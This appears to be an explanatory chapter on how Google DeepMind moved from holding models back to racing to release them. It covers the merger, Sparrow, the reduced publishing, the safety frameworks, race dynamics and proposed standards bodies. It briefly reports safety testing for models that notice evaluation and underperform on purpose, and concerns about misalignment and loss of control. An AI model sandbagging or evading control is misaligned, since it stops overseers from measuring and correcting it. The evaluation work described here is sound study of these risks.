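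The laboratories had started working together before the announcement. In the weeks after Bard's poor start, engineers from Brain and DeepMind began building a joint model called Gemini, Latin for "twins". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that he, Pichai, Jeff Dean and James Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". The merger therefore put an existing project under one management.

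### What Google promised

Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would become chief executive of the merged unit. Dean would become Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google DeepMind and what remained of Google Research. Dean's first big project would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images and sound as well as text.

Pichai promised that the merger would "significantly accelerate" progress and that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". He said the speed would come from shared talent and computing power, but did not explain how the merger would improve safety.

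Hassabis's memo was more specific about changes inside the laboratory, where he wanted greater speed and simpler decisions. A new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee the direction of research, and Eli Collins, who had helped to launch Bard, joined the leadership as vice president of product. Neither Hassabis nor Pichai mentioned the Institutional Review Committee, the internal ethics board that had debated publishing Chinchilla, or gave any other group a say over releases. The committee may have continued anyway, but DeepMind now had a senior executive responsible for turning research into products, a job nobody is known to have had for Gopher or Sparrow.

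Google initially left its research on responsible AI in Google Research, under Manyika. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was consolidating more of the company's model-building in Google DeepMind, and the responsible AI teams moved there too. The teams were now closer to the models, but they also answered to the managers who had to ship those models.

### Who pressed whom

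Reviews of Mallaby's biography attribute the pressure to Pichai. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, writes that Pichai demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model, and that Hassabis accepted, although he would rather have used AI on disease or climate change. This can't be quite right, because DeepMind had already built Gopher and Chinchilla. Pichai could still demand that DeepMind make a language model its main business and let people outside use it. *Book review*, in the newsletter AI Book Review, also describes Pichai as driving the merger.

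Hassabis had his own reasons to agree. About five months after ChatGPT appeared, he told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked their tanks on the lawn". TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer, words the remark slightly differently and dates it to the week ChatGPT went viral. If the earlier date is right, Hassabis felt under attack before Google's code red, and while he was warning TIME's readers against moving fast. The later date is more reliable because it comes from Mallaby's book, though Hassabis may well have used the image more than once.

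Hassabis also gained considerable power. In 2021 DeepMind's founders had failed to win more independence from Google. Two years later he gave up much of their remaining separation, but took charge of Brain's researchers and Google's most important project. According to TBPN Digest, he has told Mallaby several times that building Gemini no longer distracts from the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, because better language models are now the way to get there. This belief was convenient for him, but his view of language models had been changing since GPT-3.

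Even so, the adjustment was hard. *Book review* quotes Hassabis describing a move "from exploration to exploitation, from science to engineering, from research to products".

### How the merged laboratory worked

Many people expected the merger to fail, since it joined two rival groups eight time zones apart in the middle of a race. Mallaby thinks it succeeded largely because Hassabis brought in the "strike team", a method he knew from making video games. Researchers normally follow their own ideas, but at a time managers choose, everyone switches to working on one shared codebase with a defined goal. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way, and according to TBPN Digest, Brain had nothing like it.

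About two and a half years after the merger, Google released Gemini 3, which beat its rivals' models. Nolan reports that OpenAI then declared a code red of its own. The strike team probably helped, but Mallaby gives most of the credit to Hassabis, the subject of his biography. Google also had its own chips, an enormous cloud business and Pichai's willingness to pay for all of it.

Google kept moving products into the laboratory. In October 2024 Pichai took the team behind the Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, out of the search and advertising division and put it under Hassabis. Peers argued in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* that the old arrangement had held Google back in its competition with OpenAI. That arrangement had certainly left the chatbot with managers whose division's main income it might reduce.

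Noam Shazeer, who had left in 2021 because Google would not release LaMDA, came back in 2024 and helped lead Gemini. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. By then Google had fallen behind a second time, and one engineer told Nolan that the company had been too busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT to notice how important coding would become.

The laboratory became even less separate from Google in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory and oversee Gemini's development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said nobody had pushed him out.

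Three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a shift of power to California, and one told Nolan that many people were upset at "losing some of the separation from Alphabet". Google disputed this, saying the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London.

### What happened to Sparrow

Google never launched Sparrow as a product. *Book review* groups it with Bard among early responses to ChatGPT that were "shelved or off-target". That description leaves open whether invited users ever got the private trial Hassabis had described to TIME.

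GPT-4 had made Sparrow look outdated within six months of Sparrow's publication. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions, against 67.6% for Chinchilla, the model underneath Sparrow. Once DeepMind and Brain were building Gemini together, they had little reason to use engineers and chips to prepare a 2022 chatbot for the public.

OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 described "rule-based reward models" and cited the Sparrow paper. Like Sparrow's rule model, these judge whether a reply follows written rules, and training then rewards the chatbot accordingly. The main difference is that DeepMind trained its judge on human raters' decisions, whereas OpenAI had GPT-4 itself judge replies against a written rubric. OpenAI's customers could use a chatbot trained with a method similar to DeepMind's while DeepMind had still not released Sparrow.

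Some of Sparrow's best-known authors also left. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Mia Glaese and Nat McAleese, the paper's first two authors, went to OpenAI. The three took much of the knowledge of how Sparrow worked to a competitor and a regulator's adviser, though their careers aren't evidence of what they thought of DeepMind's decision to hold it back.

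### Publishing less

In February 2023, the month after Hassabis complained about "freeloaders," Dean told Google's researchers that they could now share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, The Washington Post reported that May.

The results were visible in December, when Google described the first Gemini models but did not disclose the parameter counts of the two larger versions or how much text it had used to train them. DeepMind had published both figures for Chinchilla, along with a formula for choosing them.

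In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it even harder to publish research. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which excerpts the report, "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said.

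DeepMind had waited longer than six months in the past. It published its paper on Gopher almost a year after training the model. But it had then published nearly everything a competitor would want to know. The new six-month delay applied to the papers that would help competitors most, in a field where a method can be out of date in that time.

Three former researchers said that the laboratory was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back such work can be reasonable, because a rival needs time to repair its safeguards before a way to break them becomes public.

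A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the laboratory did not block papers about security flaws and still published hundreds of papers a year. The same person said the changes would help researchers who had been wasting time on work that would never get approval. The company said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. These replies and most of what the scientists described can both be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that matter most to its competitors.

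The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported one start-up's complaint that the rules would slow progress across the field, a slowdown that people worried about a race might welcome.

But the rules the scientists described were a poor way to deal with that worry. According to them, Google DeepMind judged a paper by what competitors could do with it and how it would make Gemini look. Hiding Gemini's weaknesses does not protect the people who use it, and a laboratory concerned about safety would judge a paper by the harm it could do.

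Before 2023, DeepMind told competitors how it built its language models but let nobody use them. Since the merger, it has made its models available to almost anybody and disclosed much less about how it builds them. This change is easier to explain by what the laboratory was producing than by how worried it was. Publishing a method earned DeepMind credit while its product was papers, but Google had reason to protect its methods once it was selling access to the models.

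One large exception to the reversal is Gemma, a family of smaller Google DeepMind models whose weights anyone, including competitors, can download and study. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* notes that the laboratory now builds Gemma from the same research as Gemini. Pichai said the models had been downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026.

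### From the first Gemini to the late model card

Google released the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, a little over a year after ChatGPT, and put the middle-sized version, Pro, into Bard the same day. It held back Ultra, the largest, for about two months, saying the model needed more RLHF and further safety checks, including attacks by outside testers. DeepMind's researchers had recommended this kind of staged release in 2021 but never got to try it.

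Google was less careful with the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April, and critics said the card lacked detail. Google said it had tested the model for safety and would publish documentation once the model was generally available. It called the release "experimental", as it had when defending Bard's launch in 2023.

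In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise, made at an international summit in Seoul, to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside bodies had tested the model. The complaint was about disclosure, and nobody showed that Google had skipped the tests. But outsiders could not check whether it had, even though millions of people were already using the model.

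| First outside access | Model | Who got it | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini Pro | The public, through Bard | Technical report the same day |
| February 2024 | Gemini Ultra | Paying subscribers | Covered by the December report, later updated |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The public, as an "experimental" model | Model card about three weeks later |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | The public | Separate safety report the same month |
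| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cybersecurity defenders | Safety report in October |

### Thresholds, at last

DeepMind had never said how safe Gopher or Sparrow would have to be before outsiders could use them. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra protection. It has revised the framework three times, most recently in April 2026.

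The framework defines "critical capability levels", each describing an ability that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing about it, such as giving real help to someone attempting a serious cyberattack. Researchers test each new model for early signs of these abilities. If a model gets close to a level, the company has to work out what protections the model needs. Google DeepMind (2025) added a more detailed process that ends with an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

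*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two changes from April 2026. The company added lower "tracked" levels, which start the process when a risk is significant but not yet critical. It also raised the standard of security against insiders and well-funded criminals, because a thief who copies a model's weights can ignore the company's decisions about access.

The framework sets the kind of threshold DeepMind was once criticised for lacking, but for different dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an "exploratory" approach to misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

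Most of the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2021 are missing from that list. Irving said DeepMind was withholding Sparrow because of its "biases and flaws", which were stereotypes, insults and ordinary false statements. The framework doesn't make any of these a reason to stop a release, and Google deals with them through its general policies and testing. The 2021 list deliberately left out loss of control, which now has a long chapter in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

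That is a sensible order of priorities for much more powerful models, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is more dangerous than one that gets a tennis champion wrong. But Google also stopped holding models back for faults it had once considered too serious for the public, though it had not eliminated those faults. Google still sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, although it now pays attention to outside testers, and Hassabis has since proposed a standards body for the industry.

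### Caution in 2026

A delay at Google DeepMind is no longer good evidence of caution. In May 2026 Pichai said the next major model would arrive in June. Google missed that date and at least one more, and had not released the model by the end of September. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan the delays happened because coding had not been given enough priority. Google said in August that the model was in testing and admitted that it needed to improve in coding.

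The release of Gemini 4 Argon looks more deliberate. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google first gave the model only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders and took part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Google said it would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, describes the arrangement, called the Fairwind Program. Vetted defenders got a version without the usual guardrails, since a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to people trying to prevent them. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview similarly that April, so Google was following a practice its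 competitors had already accepted, and giving the model to defenders did little to weaken its competitive position.

Argon's performance may also have been a reason to go slowly. Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Google employees had found it disappointing. Google called the report inaccurate, and Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini's products, told Mills that many colleagues were relying on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems.

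*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach on 13 October, about two weeks after the first defenders got access. The safety report from the same month, which is more than 90 pages long, covers tests by outsiders, attempts to get around the safeguards, and whether a model might notice that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI now does some parts of that research. DeepMind published nothing comparable about the dangers of Gopher until almost a year after training it, but no outsider had been able to use the model.

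Google has relaxed its limits on what customers may do with its models. According to TBPN Digest, DeepMind's founders made a ban on weapons work a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

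Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, just 13 days after announcing it. On 28 October, Google introduced it as its strongest model, with particular strength in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

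## Did holding back do any good, and could it have lasted?

Google DeepMind now releases its models to the public within weeks of announcing them, so the restraint of 2020–2022 is over. People still disagree about whether holding back did any good. Some think DeepMind drew less money and attention to a dangerous technology by staying quiet, which gave everyone more time. Others think it helped its rivals by publishing papers, gave the public nothing, and left OpenAI to decide what a chatbot launch should look like.

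### What a low profile bought

In spring 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended DeepMind's quietness in *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*. He wrote that DeepMind had led the hype about artificial general intelligence from about 2013 to 2016 and then stepped back. He thought it could have promoted AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, much harder, for example. He saw "a very solid chance" that DeepMind had done this on purpose, at some disadvantage to itself.

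Soares expects an AI arms race to kill everyone, so he considers it a public service to make AI look less exciting to investors. Despite his praise, he was sad that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, and he wanted the lab to stop making AI more capable until researchers knew far more about controlling it.

Hype can start a race between AI companies. After ChatGPT came out, Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI, and Google moved staff from other departments onto AI products. If a popular DeepMind chatbot had started the race earlier, everyone would have had less time to prepare.

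DeepMind finished Gopher 23 months before ChatGPT appeared, so its restraint can't have delayed the rush by much more than that. The delay was probably a lot shorter, and several months is a reasonable guess. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for well over two years without causing a rush, and similar access to Gopher probably wouldn't have caused one either. People wanted a free chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind had nothing like that to show until Sparrow, about two months before ChatGPT, although it could have built one sooner if it had tried.

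Some readers of the post doubted that DeepMind had been quiet. The company had promoted Gato and the programming system AlphaCode, and a prediction market about Twitter buzz had ranked it among the top three AI laboratories for 2022. One reader thought DeepMind had played down AlphaStar because strong players had learned to beat it. These are fair points about motive, but a low profile keeps investors away even if it is unplanned.

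Another reader didn't want to be "blindsided by something extremely capable" that a company had developed quietly. This is a stronger objection, because people can only use extra time if they know there is something to prepare for. DeepMind's researchers used 2021 to list risks and attack their own model, but outsiders didn't know Gopher existed, and forecasters underestimated how good AI would be at exams.

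### Who used the Chinchilla paper

According to the formula in DeepMind's March 2022 paper, no model trained on 300 billion tokens, the usual amount at the time, could quite match Chinchilla, however large it was. Rivals following the old advice could have kept buying chips and still fallen short. The margin is thin and the formula's constants are unreliable, but *Agentic Large Language Models* cites later studies that reproduced the general finding and showed it was robust.

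Even Google Brain had not applied the lesson to its largest model, PaLM, which it described that spring. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter it would have needed almost 11 trillion tokens. In *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, the blogger irhum calls PaLM substantially undertrained and credits DeepMind's paper with an industry-wide shift to smaller models trained for longer.

Meta published a similar model 11 months after the Chinchilla paper. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA* that the Chinchilla scaling laws had inspired their training method. Their largest model had 65 billion parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion, and both were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat Chinchilla on all but one of the common-sense tests with scores for both models, and came a few points behind on the MMLU exam questions. Meta used only publicly available text,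 and estimated that a model of this size took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips.

Meta then gave the models to researchers who applied for them. So the first outsiders known to have used a model that followed Chinchilla's recipe and performed about as well got it from a DeepMind competitor.

Touvron and colleagues also took the idea further to make their models cheaper to run. They trained one with about 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, roughly seven times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and found that it was still improving. A version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single chip. By 2024, Meta had trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

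Smaller groups used the paper too. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) described a family of models that the chip company Cerebras trained by DeepMind's rules and released for anyone to download. Epoch AI, whose researchers found the flaws in the fitted formula, lists several projects that had already relied on the formula's numbers. One group used them to estimate the carbon emissions from training, and another to choose the size of a model called TeenyTinyLlama.

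The paper came out too late to have much influence on ChatGPT, however. OpenAI finished the main training of the underlying model in early 2022, and the paper was published at the end of March. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4 or how much text it was trained on, so outsiders can't tell whether that model benefited from the paper.

Other laboratories would probably have found the result eventually, since any company that could afford a few hundred smaller training runs could have discovered the flaw in the earlier advice. Hassabis said that others already knew. Publication mostly helped developers who were behind, perhaps saving them several months, and so brought in more competitors. DeepMind may have slowed the field by a few months by keeping its models private, but it probably undid much of that delay by explaining how to build them.

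### What a release would have taught

Withholding the models also kept DeepMind from learning from users. OpenAI found that people misused its models in ways it hadn't expected. More importantly, Hassabis did not know how many people wanted a chatbot until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Learning this way has limits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that a "wait and see" approach to safety failures leaves customers and the public exposed, which matters most when the harm is catastrophic or irreversible. That is a good reason not to release a model that can attack hospital computers as a way of testing it, but a much weaker reason to keep Gopher from a few dozen academics, who could have coped with an insult or a wrong answer.

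By launching before Google, OpenAI also set the norm for chatbot releases. It offered ChatGPT free to anyone with an account and warned that the answers might be wrong, and Google did something similar with Bard a few months later. If DeepMind had launched Sparrow first, with evidence beside its answers, people might have come to expect sources from the start.

That might not have worked, though. Google had already tried a cautious release with AI Test Kitchen in August 2022, and no competitor felt obliged to copy it. A launch sets a norm only if the product is popular, and many of the limits that make a chatbot safe also make it less interesting to use.

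### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a race can push laboratories into taking risks that none of them wants. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

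A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

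s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
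| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, the danger rises with more teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more knowledge of the teams' abilities. When all the teams know each other's ability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. A leader far ahead can be careful, but it has to take more risks as a rival catches up.

That is fairly close to what happened at Google. Its managers could refuse to release LaMDA while they believed they were comfortably ahead. After ChatGPT came out, they saw that they had a close rival, and within weeks they were speeding up reviews and accepting more risk. The model also gives some support to DeepMind's decision to keep quiet about Gopher for a year, which kept competitors from knowing what they had to beat.

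Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, and Google merged its two laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. But the laboratories already had the same owner, so they were far from the most hostile pair in the field. Google merged them to compete harder with OpenAI, and the model does not include the possibility that a merger increases competition with other teams.

The model fits Google badly in other ways. Google had already built its chatbot and was racing only to release it. A disaster in the model ruins everybody, whereas Bard's telescope error mainly hurt Alphabet's shareholders. In the model, whatever the teams know is true, but OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour.

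Most importantly, the model has a single winner. Google came second with its chatbot and still had 900 million regular users by May 2026. Askell and colleagues had pointed out that latecomers can benefit by building on the leader's research and learning from its experience of the market. They added that AI might be a race without a finish, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he had always been "very confident" that Google would return to the top, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. If Google's managers had been as confident in December 2022, they could have taken longer over Bard.

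### Could the laboratories have agreed to wait?

Competition doesn't always make products unsafe. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulators and courts make it expensive to sell a dangerous medicine. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, argued that the pressures to make products safe were weaker in AI. Buyers couldn't easily judge how safe a system was, much of the harm fell on people who never bought it, and few rules were aimed at AI.

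They therefore described responsible development as a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei later feared. Their five conditions that make cooperation easier were mostly missing in late 2022:

- **Trust between the companies.** OpenAI acted on a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch.
- **Large shared gains from cooperating.** The companies would have gained time to fix their chatbots, but few executives seem to have valued that very highly.
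- **Little to lose if others break the agreement.** Google could lose part of its search business.
- **Little to gain from breaking it.** ChatGPT attracted more than a million users in five days.
- **Large shared losses if everyone breaks it.** A rude or inaccurate chatbot was unlikely to ruin the whole industry.

An agreement not to release chatbots could also have been illegal. Askell and colleagues noted that antitrust law exists to stop competitors from cooperating in ways that harm their customers, and people turned out to want chatbots very much. A pact on minimum testing would have been easier to defend than one not to launch.

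Without an agreement, one careful laboratory can't achieve much by holding back. Suppose that five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a popular chatbot in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one of them will never release, the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Over two years, the chances are about 11% and 17%. These numbers are invented, and real laboratories watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but restraint still fails as soon as the least cautious laboratory releases a chatbot. By autumn 2022, at least OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and DeepMind had working chatbots.

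In his biography of Hassabis, Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer who otherwise admired the book wasn't convinced. The book includes a claim that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to restrain the American companies, though the reviewer couldn't tell whether this was Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's. The reviewer replied that countries more hostile to each other than the US and China had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation. Much of Mallaby's account also traces the race to Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose reasons had nothing to do with China.

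The reviewer is right about how this race started. OpenAI was worried about Anthropic, a company in the same city, and Google was worried about OpenAI and Microsoft. China had little to do with it. If Altman had decided not to release ChatGPT in November 2022, the race would have started later, but probably not years later, because so many laboratories already had chatbots. Restraint could have lasted much longer only if the companies had agreed on it or a government had imposed it, and neither was a serious prospect.

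### What Hassabis has wanted since

Hassabis has said several times that he would have preferred to go slower. "We would have left it in the lab for longer," he told the Guardian in August 2025 (reposted by Fanatical Futurist, 2025), adding that he would have liked to do more work like AlphaFold first. In January 2026, while discussing shortages of memory chips and other obstacles, he told Semafor that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

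At Davos that month, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other major AI company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the journalist Robert Wright. In a joint session with Dario Amodei, he said a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would need coordination.

Amodei also wished for more time. When the moderator told him he could slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out." Their two companies had not agreed to slow down in the three years since ChatGPT, though they had little reason to try while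 others kept going.

Hassabis risks little by supporting a pause that nobody expects, but his position is at least consistent. A reader of Soares's post recalled a podcast from about a year earlier, before ChatGPT, in which Hassabis had already talked about pausing AI development. By June 2026 he was warning at Stanford GSB about a "race to the bottom" and calling for regulation quick enough to keep up.

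On 14 July he made a concrete proposal. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body to test the most advanced models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers with the industry's money and under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan works roughly like this:

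- The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores highly enough counts as "frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from. Weaker models are exempt.
- At first, companies voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.
- Once the tests work reliably, a model has to pass them before a company can deploy it in the United States.
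- The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis also told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the watchdog's board, and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He had already briefed the Trump administration and the heads of other laboratories. Amodei and Altman broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before the public gets them (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

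The proposal is close to what Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019. If every company has to wait for the same tests, none falls behind by being careful. DeepMind had no such protection in 2022. Judging by the proposal, Hassabis also seems to have concluded that a laboratory can't make a lasting difference by keeping its own models private.

Soares, who had praised DeepMind's earlier quietness, was disappointed that the plan focused on finding out whether models were dangerous without saying what to do about the ones that were. The coordinated slowdown is a partial answer, but Hassabis didn't explain who would order it or how anyone would enforce it. The tests also come shortly before release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without submitting it. The plan's legal footing matters too, because the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency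 with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, as Fortune (2026) noted.

In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk had supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them.

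His objection became more serious when the companies dropped the government from the plan. They had first wanted federal oversight, but later in September Stan (2026) described a body of their own in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without a law behind it, such a body can't stop a company that refuses to join, and three competitors that agree to delay their products may face questions from antitrust authorities.

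### Holding back in 2026

In 2026 the pressure to hold models back came partly from the US government. In June it froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order. According to Axios, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

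These delays lasted only weeks. Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" and thought Washington needed something more robust than improvised orders. Withholding a model also protects people less than it did in 2021. Gopher could only produce text, so keeping it in the lab prevented nearly all the harm it could do to the public. A model that can operate computers and help build its successor may be dangerous even when only the company uses it.
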